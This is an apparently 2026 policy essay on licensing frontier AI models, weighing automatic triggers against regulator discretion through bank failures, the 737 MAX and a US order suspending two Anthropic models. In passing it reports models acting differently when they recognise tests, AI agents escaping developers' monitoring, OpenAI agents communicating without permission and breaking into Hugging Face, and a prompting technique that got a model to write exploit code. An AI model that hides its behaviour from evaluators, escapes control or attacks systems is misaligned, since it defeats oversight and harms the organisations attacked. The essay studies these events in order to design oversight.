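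More realistic tests may help with that. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of them, far below Apollo's figure, though the tasks and settings were too different to compare the figures directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another method. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, so the law would have to give outside testers that access.

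Outside testers can also choose their own methods, as the West Virginia researchers did, provided the developer doesn't pick and pay them in ways that pressure them.

To check incident counts, a regulator could stage escapes and see how many the developer's monitoring catches. In the earlier example, one developer had ten real escapes and reported eight, while the other had twenty and reported six. If the regulator staged 50 escapes at each, the first would catch about 40 and the second about 15. Dividing each developer's reported escapes by its detection rate, 80% for the first and 30% for the second, gives estimates of 10 and 20 real escapes. If the staged escapes resembled the real ones, the careful developer would no longer look worse than the careless one.

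### Does discretion escape the problem?

A regulator with discretion can act on a suspicion that no trigger covers. Volkswagen spent more than a year after the road tests giving officials technical excuses. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after American regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The regulators could withhold approval without first proving that the company had cheated. A rule that tied approval only to the laboratory test would have obliged them to approve the cars.

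But those regulators had help from outsiders who measured the cars on public roads. Outsiders can't measure a model that a developer uses only internally. The developer decides which tests to run and which transcripts to show, and it can describe an actual break-in as only a vulnerability. Under a discretionary system, it has to reassure a few officials rather than get under an exact number. Banks manage their capital ratios to stay above fixed levels, and they also spend heavily on persuading their supervisors.

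Officials may also want reassurance. Ministers who had promised shorter waits under the English targets had little interest in finding false records, which Bevan and Hood compare to Admiral Nelson putting a telescope to his blind eye. A regulator that has declared a model safe has much the same reason not to look for false records from its developer.

Discretion also makes a promise of leniency less believable. Pilots distrusted a program run by the agency that could punish them, and an AI developer would have similar doubts about an official who could choose whether to be lenient. Developers would probably disclose more under a fixed rule protecting prompt reports than they would if they had to rely on a regulator's reputation for fairness, even if suspension itself were left to the regulator's judgment.

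### How to tell whether developers are gaming

Inspectors could see the spike at eight minutes because ambulance services record thousands of calls. Perhaps 20 frontier models a year would be too few to show such a pattern around a threshold. A regulator could instead have an independent laboratory retest each model, using the developer's own tools. If developers' scores were equally likely to be too high or too low, they would fall below the laboratory's for 15 or more of the 20 models only about 2 percent of the time. Such a result would mean developers were testing too weakly. If it appeared mainly in models close to the threshold, carelessness would be unlikely to explain it.

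For incidents, the most telling figure would be the share that victims or other outsiders discover first. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself. If a government began recording this share before it tied suspension to incident counts, a sharp rise afterwards would suggest that developers had started to hide incidents or had stopped looking for them. Staged escapes could help distinguish the two. If a developer's monitoring still caught most staged escapes but its reports of real incidents had nearly stopped, the regulator would have reason to suspect it of hiding them.

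## Would officials act in time? Evidence from bank regulation

A regulator can receive accurate reports and still act too late. US bank regulators provide some of the best evidence on this, because they can close a bank and end its charter (its license to operate), and they have worked under both discretion and automatic triggers. In the 1980s, they decided case by case when to close a failing savings institution. Since Congress passed the Prompt Corrective Action law in 1991, they have had to act when a bank's capital falls to fixed levels.

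### Why regulators left insolvent thrifts open

Savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money for home mortgages, mostly at interest rates fixed for decades. When rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages. Many became insolvent, meaning they owed more than their assets were worth. A federal fund insured the deposits, so customers had little reason to withdraw their money, and an insolvent thrift could stay open for years if regulators let it.

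Regulators often delayed closing insolvent thrifts, partly because they hoped that interest rates would fall and the thrifts would recover. Of 237 thrifts that were insolvent by ordinary accounting standards in 1982, 68 had regained solvency by 1987, 92 had merged or closed, and 77 were still insolvent. Some of the 68 recovered by raising money from investors, which a strict regulator would have demanded anyway.

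Regulators also lacked the money to close insolvent thrifts. The insurance fund had to pay depositors whenever a thrift closed, and by the end of 1986 the fund was insolvent. The Reagan administration asked Congress for $15 billion. The industry lobbied for less, and in 1987 Congress authorized $10.8 billion and told regulators to be lenient with thrifts in depressed regions. That year five senators met regulators about Lincoln Savings, a California thrift whose owner had raised money for their campaigns. Examiners recommended that spring that the government take over Lincoln, but it didn't do so until April 1989.

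Regulators had also made insolvency harder to see. Between 1980 and 1982 they cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent to 3 percent, and they let thrifts that sold loans at a loss spread that loss over many years. According to *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess*, weak measures like these let the insurance fund avoid recording its own losses, which "protected the reputations and careers of top officials".

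Delay was expensive because the owners of an insolvent thrift have a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift has $95 million of assets and owes depositors $100 million, so closing it now would cost the insurance fund $5 million. If it stays open, the owners can have it make an investment with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $30 million. They keep $5 million if the investment succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails, because their stake is already gone. The fund pays nothing in the first case and $35 million in the second, or $17.5 million on average.

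The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1991 that failing to close thrifts as soon as they became insolvent had cost $66 billion, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. The total bill for 1,130 thrifts was $127 billion, so prompt closure would have cost about half as much.

The estimate is rough. CBO used approximate market values because thrifts' own accounts were misleading. Regulators had closed some thrifts that looked highly capitalized and left open others that were insolvent even on paper. One critic called the research "flawed on a fundamental count". *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter to the editor in American Banker, rejected that charge. But even if CBO overstated the cost of delay by half, the true figure would still be $44 billion.

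### The law of 1991

In 1988 the economists George Benston and George Kaufman proposed a system that became known as structured early intervention and resolution. It would sort banks into bands by their capital, roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. As a bank fell through the bands, regulators would first be allowed and then required to restrict it. They would have to close it while it still had some capital left, so that ideally neither depositors nor the insurance fund would lose anything. Benston and Kaufman wanted to measure capital at market value, so that a fall in the price of a bank's assets would show up quickly.

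In *Bank Supervision* (1991), GAO told Congress that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases it examined of banks that had trouble meeting capital standards. The regulators had wide discretion but preferred to work informally with banks. GAO found that in about half of the cases, their efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. It wanted a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices.

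Congress passed a version of these ideas in December 1991, but it tied the mandatory steps to capital and left regulators to measure most assets at their recorded value. The table gives the levels in force during the 2008 crisis, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, and total capital adds some kinds of debt and reserves. A risky loan counts more than a safe bond toward risk-weighted assets.

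| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / all assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, limits on growth, and permission needed for acquisitions and new branches |
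| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as selling shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Any | Any | Tangible equity at or below 2% | Receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless regulators justify another course |

Before 2015, a bank had to meet the minimums for all three ratios to count as adequately capitalized. A bank with 9 percent total capital and 6 percent Tier 1 capital was still undercapitalized if its leverage ratio was 3.5 percent. In 2015 regulators raised the Tier 1 risk-weighted minimums and added another measure.

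The last category is the nearest thing in banking to automatic revocation. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the regulator must appoint a receiver, who sells or winds up the bank, or a conservator, who runs it in the meantime. The regulator can choose another course only if it documents why and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees that this would better limit losses to the deposit insurance fund. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one.

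The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell that low. A bank could therefore stay open for about a year with almost no capital. Regulators can still make an exception if the bank has positive net worth, is following its plan, is profitable or improving, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

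The U.S. Code therefore combines several of the forms proposed for AI. The restrictions on an undercapitalized bank are a minimum response, and the 90-day rule is a presumptive trigger. But regulators, not the bank, must overcome the presumption, so an official who wants to wait must give written reasons and persuade a second agency.

Regulators kept considerable discretion elsewhere. Congress let them set most of the capital levels. With a 4 percent minimum for the last ratio, they could have set the critical level anywhere from 2 to 2.6 percent, and they chose 2. They also choose which stronger measure to impose on a significantly undercapitalized bank. If a bank with adequate capital behaves unsafely, they may treat it as if it were one category lower, but they don't have to. Examiners also influence the ratios when they judge whether a bank's loans are likely to be repaid.

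The law also puts pressure on the regulators after a failure. If a bank's collapse costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, now usually $50 million, an inspector general must investigate why and review how the agency supervised the bank. A licensing law for AI could similarly require an independent review of the regulator whenever a licensed model causes serious harm. Officials would then know that, if such harm occurred, reviewers would read the warnings they had received.

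### What happened in the 2008 crisis

Early research on the law was mixed. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after it passed without taking offsetting credit risks. But the economy was recovering and international capital rules were changing during the same period, so it is hard to attribute all of the increase to the law. Two studies cited by GAO gave reason to doubt that the trigger would operate early enough. Peek and Rosengren (1996) found that examiners were likely to know about a bank's problems before its capital fell to the trigger level. Jones and King (1995) found that most banks at significant risk of failure between 1984 and 1989 would not have counted as undercapitalized under the new law.

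The financial crisis was the law's first severe test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 were open and out of trouble. Another 25 banks failed without ever being classified as undercapitalized.

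Each of the 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that bypassed the process. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the law reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, GAO would have had trouble detecting a small benefit.

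This comparison also leaves out the law's effect on banks that never failed. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers. Regulators also said the law helped state officials close critically undercapitalized banks despite heavy political pressure, which they had failed to do with the thrifts. The 90-day limit gave the FDIC time to find buyers, which led to higher bids. So the law probably made closures faster and more orderly, but it did little to rescue banks or prevent losses once they were in trouble.

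The main weakness was that capital falls late. When borrowers stop paying, a bank first reports overdue loans, then lower earnings, and its capital may not fall until it records the losses. Nearly half of the 270 failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. About 40 percent entered the process in one of the two lowest categories, skipping the one above them.

Other signs appeared much sooner. GAO found that regulators had put 82.5 percent of 252 failed banks on a watch list within the two years before they failed.

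| Warning | Time before failure |
|---|---|
| Regulators put the bank on a watch list | 631 days (median) |
| Examiners gave it a 3 (1 is best, 5 is worst) in at least one area | 459 days (median) |
| Its capital fell below the minimum | Two quarters or less for nearly half of those affected |

Regulators were allowed to act on the earlier warnings, but many waited. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days, and 28 percent received none until their last 90. Regulators acted sooner as the crisis went on, and these figures fell to 22 and 8 percent for later failures. Regulators had been similarly slow in the cases GAO studied in 1991, when they had no triggers.

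A trigger based on the earlier signs would also catch many banks that were not about to fail. The FDIC had 860 banks on its problem list in September 2010, and 92 banks failed in 2011. Even if all 92 had been on the list, about nine in ten listed banks did not fail that year. Closing a bank for being on the list would have been unreasonable, but requiring it to stop growing might not have been. GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers other than capital, and most of the experts it surveyed wanted to keep the law but change it.

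The regulators considered such triggers but did not add them. GAO then asked Congress to require them and reports that Congress had not acted by February 2026. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) recommends a ratio based on a bank's nonperforming assets as an early warning.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly with technology companies' deposits, which were too large for deposit insurance to cover fully. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Rising rates had hurt the thrifts in a similar way forty years earlier. GAO found that SVB's capital measures were still strong in 2022, so the 1991 law did not require regulators to act.

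The capital figures looked strong because the rules let SVB ignore most of the fall in the value of its bonds. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, while its equity was about $16 billion. Subtracting that loss would have left equity at less than 1 percent of its $212 billion in assets, below the critical level of 2 percent. A trigger based on market values, as Benston and Kaufman had wanted, could have taken effect months before the bank failed.

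The trigger that Congress did enact would not have helped by the end. SVB announced on March 8, 2023, that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California closed the bank on March 10. For comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

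Supervisors had long known that SVB was badly run. In his cover letter to the review by the Federal Reserve (2023), Vice Chair Michael Barr wrote that they "failed to take forceful enough action". The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that supervisors sent SVB six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals in November 2021, yet still rated its liquidity satisfactory. They first downgraded the bank in August 2022, then spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement to commit it to improving. SVB failed before they delivered the agreement.

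The review describes supervisors who sought consensus and kept collecting evidence while SVB got worse. It found no unethical behavior. Staff said they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. They had also recently rated SVB satisfactory, and some questioned whether it was reasonable to change the rating so soon. An AI regulator that had just approved a model could easily hesitate for the same reason.

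A fixed threshold also contributed to the delay. In 2018 the Fed raised the asset size at which a bank receives more demanding supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which postponed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. According to the Fed, supervisors held back as SVB approached $100 billion because senior officials worried about applying large-bank standards too early. Staff described a "cliff effect" when SVB crossed the threshold and they had to build a new team. SVB would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. Officials can treat a trigger as permission to do nothing until it is met, so legislators who set one for AI would need to state explicitly that the regulator may act sooner.

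### Would a different trigger have worked?

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. According to dates published by the Federal Reserve, 15 had been open for more than a year, and five of those were in the more serious class, "matters requiring immediate attention". The oldest of the five dated from June 3, 2020. If the law had stopped a bank from growing once such a finding had been open for a year, the restriction would have begun in June 2021, 21 months before the failure, while SVB was still expanding rapidly.

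But the old findings were mostly about information technology and planning for withdrawals. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about it until November 2022. A trigger based on overdue findings would therefore have depended on examiners' willingness to issue them. If a finding led automatically to a restriction, a cautious examiner might have been even more inclined to give verbal advice instead. Judging whether this is a good trigger would also require knowing how many sound banks had findings more than a year old.

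Testimony submitted to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that supervisors in this case already had considerable tools but directed them at the wrong things, so more rules or "tougher" supervision would not be enough. The list of findings gives this some support, since only one of the 31 was specifically about interest rate risk. Supervisors were slow to act on the problems they had found and also slow to recognize the worst one. A trigger can help with slow action, but it helps with slow recognition only if legislators or regulators have already chosen to watch the right quantity.

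The banking cases suggest that a trigger reduces delay only when the measure it relies on changes early enough for officials to do something useful. If the regulator needs 20 days to restrict a licensee, a trigger can prevent the harm when the warning comes 60 days ahead, but neither a trigger nor a diligent official can prevent it when the warning comes one day ahead. In banking, the early warnings mostly depended on discretion, while the mandatory steps depended on a late warning.

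### How AI differs from banking

Frontier AI developers have no measure of danger equivalent to a bank's capital ratio. All of a bank's losses eventually reduce its capital, but there is no common unit for the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons and the risk that it escapes its developer's control. Capital also protects a bank directly, because each additional $10 million can absorb another $10 million of losses, whereas a developer may lower a model's test score without making the model less dangerous.

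Banking regulators can also learn from many failures. GAO tested its warning signs on 295 failed banks and their healthier peers, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. Each developer may also be so large that officials hesitate to suspend it, as they might with a large bank. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time.

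Closing a bank is easier on its customers than switching off a model would be. The FDIC often closes a bank on a Friday and sells it to another over the weekend, so most customers can use their insured deposits by Monday. Officials have less reason to waive a closure when few people would suffer from it. But a business that has built its software around one model may need weeks to move to another. Regulators would find it easier to suspend a license if it required developers to help customers prepare a substitute in advance.

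The most important difference is that the insurance fund can repay depositors. The fund lost tens of billions of dollars after 2007, and the FDIC rebuilt it by charging banks. That makes a 90-day grace period tolerable in banking. It would be far too long for a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, so an AI trigger for that danger would have to operate earlier and allow much less time, even if that meant more false alarms.

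### The data that would settle the question for AI

The best evidence would be a record of each serious incident and near miss, showing when the first sign appeared, when someone with the power to stop the model learned of it, when that person acted, and when any harm occurred. The Hugging Face attack provides part of one such record, since OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after an alert about two weeks before the attack. A rule that paused any test in which agents communicated without permission could have prevented the attack, but we can't tell from one case how often that rule would stop harmless work.

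Investigators would therefore also have to collect the alerts that were not followed by an incident. Developers hold most of this information in their records of past training and test runs, and a licensing law could require them to share it with the regulator. If 50 serious incidents shared a warning sign that usually appeared two weeks earlier and was otherwise rare, legislators would have good reason to make it trigger a mandatory pause. But if people with the power to stop the models had usually acted on the sign within a day, the trigger would add little except false alarms.

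The records might instead show that the warning signs usually appear only hours before the harm. Regulators would then have to rely on checks before training or release, and on controls that stop a model without waiting for an official.

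## Would officials use the power fairly?

An official who acts in time may still act for the wrong reason. Regulators may spare a dangerous model because they have grown close to its developer, or suspend a safe one because they dislike the developer. The fear of unfair suspension became concrete in June 2026, when the US government forced two of Anthropic's models out of use.

### What counts as capture

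In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, because a few companies with a lot at stake will organize while millions of people with a little at stake won't. Suppose a suspension would cost a developer $1 billion and spare 200 million people $10 of harm each. The public would gain $2 billion, but no individual has reason to spend more than $10 arguing for the suspension. The developer could sensibly spend hundreds of millions to prevent it.

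When one of the handful of frontier AI developers loses its license, the others gain its customers. A company may therefore lobby for a rival's suspension as well as against its own.

Officials can be lenient without being captured, though Stigler's theory makes it tempting to call any lenient decision capture. They may lack staff or evidence, or legislators may have told them to be lenient, as Congress did with failing thrifts in 1987. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of drug regulation, and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). People who allege capture should say what the public interest required, then show that policy repeatedly moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

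Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good. Most complaints about regulators describe weak capture, which is a reason to repair a licensing law rather than abandon it.

Their test can be reversed to judge a claim that a regulator persecuted a company. The accuser should show what the public interest required, that officials departed from it, and that they did so out of hostility.

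### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in court when the shutdown happened. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's written justification as "slim."

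On June 9 Anthropic released a new model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. It released a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

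Fortune (2026) reports that three days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the administration then contacted Anthropic. Accounts of the next few hours conflict. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix a weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic, cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, denies any refusal and says that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) instead describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the formal order.

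That order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone.

#### The legal ground

In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

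Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the controls. One is a 2018 statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a license because of a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The firm says the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for that risk, but it knows of no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreigner in every country.

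The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally was not an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still considers the order's legal framework at least plausible, unlike the one used for the earlier blacklisting. His main doubts are about the facts.

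#### The evidence

Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of this. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tested other models. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

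If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from an attacker. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Amazon's report would show which account was right, but neither side appears to have published it.

#### The government's defense

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he referred to the department's AI testing center. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said the law didn't require such a review for this kind of letter.

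Sacks argues that Anthropic itself had warned the world about Mythos, and that Fable 5 was the same model behind safeguards, so any failure of those safeguards exposed the dangerous version. The blog thezvi reproduces this argument and disputes it. Sacks also says the administration acted reluctantly, and he denies any link to the dispute with the Pentagon.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official gave Axios a third explanation, which was that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. Each explanation implies a different way for the shutdown to end.

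| Reason given | Who gave it | What would have to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence could use the models | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's control over who uses them |
| Users could get past the safeguards, and Anthropic wouldn't act | Sacks and other officials | The safeguards |
| The government's own systems were exposed | An official quoted by Axios | The government's security, which Anthropic couldn't repair |

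A developer that has to guess which of these is the real one can't know what to fix.

#### How access returned

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list of them "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, after about 18 days.

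Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or "should circumstances change", which could cover almost anything.

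So the order did lead to a quick repair. Whether the public gained from it depends on how dangerous the weakness was, which is disputed.

#### The procedure

Before the order took effect, Anthropic had no hearing and no published standard for what would lead to a shutdown. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, what the criteria were for restoring access and who would decide. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), their letter, also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler's answer about other departments covers only part of that question.

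Anthropic's customers had even less say. One of them, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### Security or retaliation?

Libertarian and left-leaning think tanks both criticized the order. The libertarian Cato Institute opposes licensing AI at all. Its analyst Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the order was worse than an "FDA for AI", because a formal agency at least has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. The left-leaning Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It concedes that the June order may have been legitimate and that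 another administration might have done the same.

Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the order "simply cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He took a job at OpenAI the following week, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026). OpenAI gained customers from the shutdown, but officials could use the same power against it, so its interests don't clearly explain his view.

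Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They were concerned because network defenders had been using the models to find weaknesses before attackers did.

Loveless (2026), an export attorney, sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who questioned the administration's motives, also told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted.

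Some evidence suggests that officials were hostile to Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which goes far beyond writing exploit code, yet the Commerce Department appears not to have sent OpenAI a similar letter.

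But Hegseth runs a different department from the one that issued the order. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the Fable order, so Anthropic wasn't the only company that officials held back. And OpenAI had contained its agents by the time it disclosed the attack, whereas Fable 5 was still on sale.

Retaliation is unproven under the reversed version of Carpenter and Moss's test. Nobody outside the dispute can say what the public interest required without seeing Amazon's report and the government's evaluation. That is a serious fault in the procedure, because an honest official with good evidence could not have cleared his name either.

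### The framework nobody has seen

The June executive order gave officials until August 1 to design a more orderly, voluntary process in which developers could let the government examine a model up to 30 days before release and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret.

Officials can reasonably keep the test tasks secret, but secrecy is much harder to justify for who is covered, the grounds for holding a model back and how to appeal. According to Spencer Fane, five senators asked for that information on August 3, along with an explanation of how officials would tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable risk.

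Participation is formally voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers didn't follow the order's path. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would take the 18 days into account.

Officials could also use the choice of trusted partners to do favors. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that lets its own party's national committee use a new model before an election but refuses the other party's. Nothing suggests that this has happened. But under an unpublished framework, the excluded party might never learn that anyone had made the decision.

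### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the opposite case, the American aviation regulator was accused of being too close to a manufacturer. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed a total of 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed a day later. That evening the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, after Canada did, citing new satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights.

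Nobody died in those three days, and waiting for data doesn't prove capture. The more damaging delay came earlier. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared a fix, and relied on new instructions to pilots in the meantime.

In its final report in 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's influence as well as poor judgment. Under a long-standing system of delegation, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. But an expert panel appointed by the transportation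 secretary found that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was an appropriate way to certify aircraft.

The evidence for at least weak capture is fairly good by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since investigators documented both the company's pressure and decisions in its favor. A frontier AI regulator would face the same conditions, because the companies have most of the expertise and nearly all of the evidence.

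A law that automatically grounded a plane whenever its estimated risk passed a fixed level might have stopped the MAX before the second crash. But the FAA's own staff produced the estimates. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that, after the Ethiopian crash, an FAA engineer had put the risk of another accident at more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines allowed. Managers considered the figure too preliminary to act on, and under an automatic trigger they could have avoided a grounding by declining to make it official.

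Foreign regulators were the more effective check because they could act on the same crash without relying on the FAA's opinion. The European Commission could provide a similar check for AI, but only for models it has the evidence to judge.

### Capturing the trigger itself

Supporters of automatic triggers say that a fixed threshold keeps officials from favoring a company because they hope to work in the industry, or punishing one because of a grudge. Opponents reply that the people who choose the threshold can have the same motives. Some of Stigler's evidence concerned numerical rules. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, supposedly to protect roads. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier ones, while states where railroads competed more directly with trucks tended to set lower limits.

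The FRONTIER Act shows how a drafter can bias later changes to a threshold. Its regulator could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. A developer just above one would have good reason to lobby for an increase, while the public could get a reduction only from Congress. The power to raise thresholds has an innocent explanation, since a fixed threshold would gradually cover ordinary companies as computing got cheaper, but that doesn't explain why the regulator couldn't lower them.

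Influence over a rule also lasts longer than influence over a single decision. Suppose a developer has an 80 percent chance of talking a regulator out of each suspension, which gives it only about a 33 percent chance of avoiding all of them over five cases. If it has a 40 percent chance of getting an exemption written into the law, it is more likely to escape suspension completely by seeking the exemption, because it has to succeed only once.

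An automatic rule has the advantage that legislators usually write it in public, with rivals, journalists and safety groups watching, and before anyone knows exactly which model it will stop. The Fable order, by contrast, went to one company in a private letter. A public rule for the whole industry protects better against persecution than against capture, because a legislature can hardly use a general threshold to suspend a single enemy but can easily set one that suits every large developer.

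### Auditors who need the next contract

Letting independent auditors decide instead of officials doesn't remove the problem if developers choose and pay the auditors. This is the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described. The FRONTIER Act would leave each large developer to hire its own auditor.

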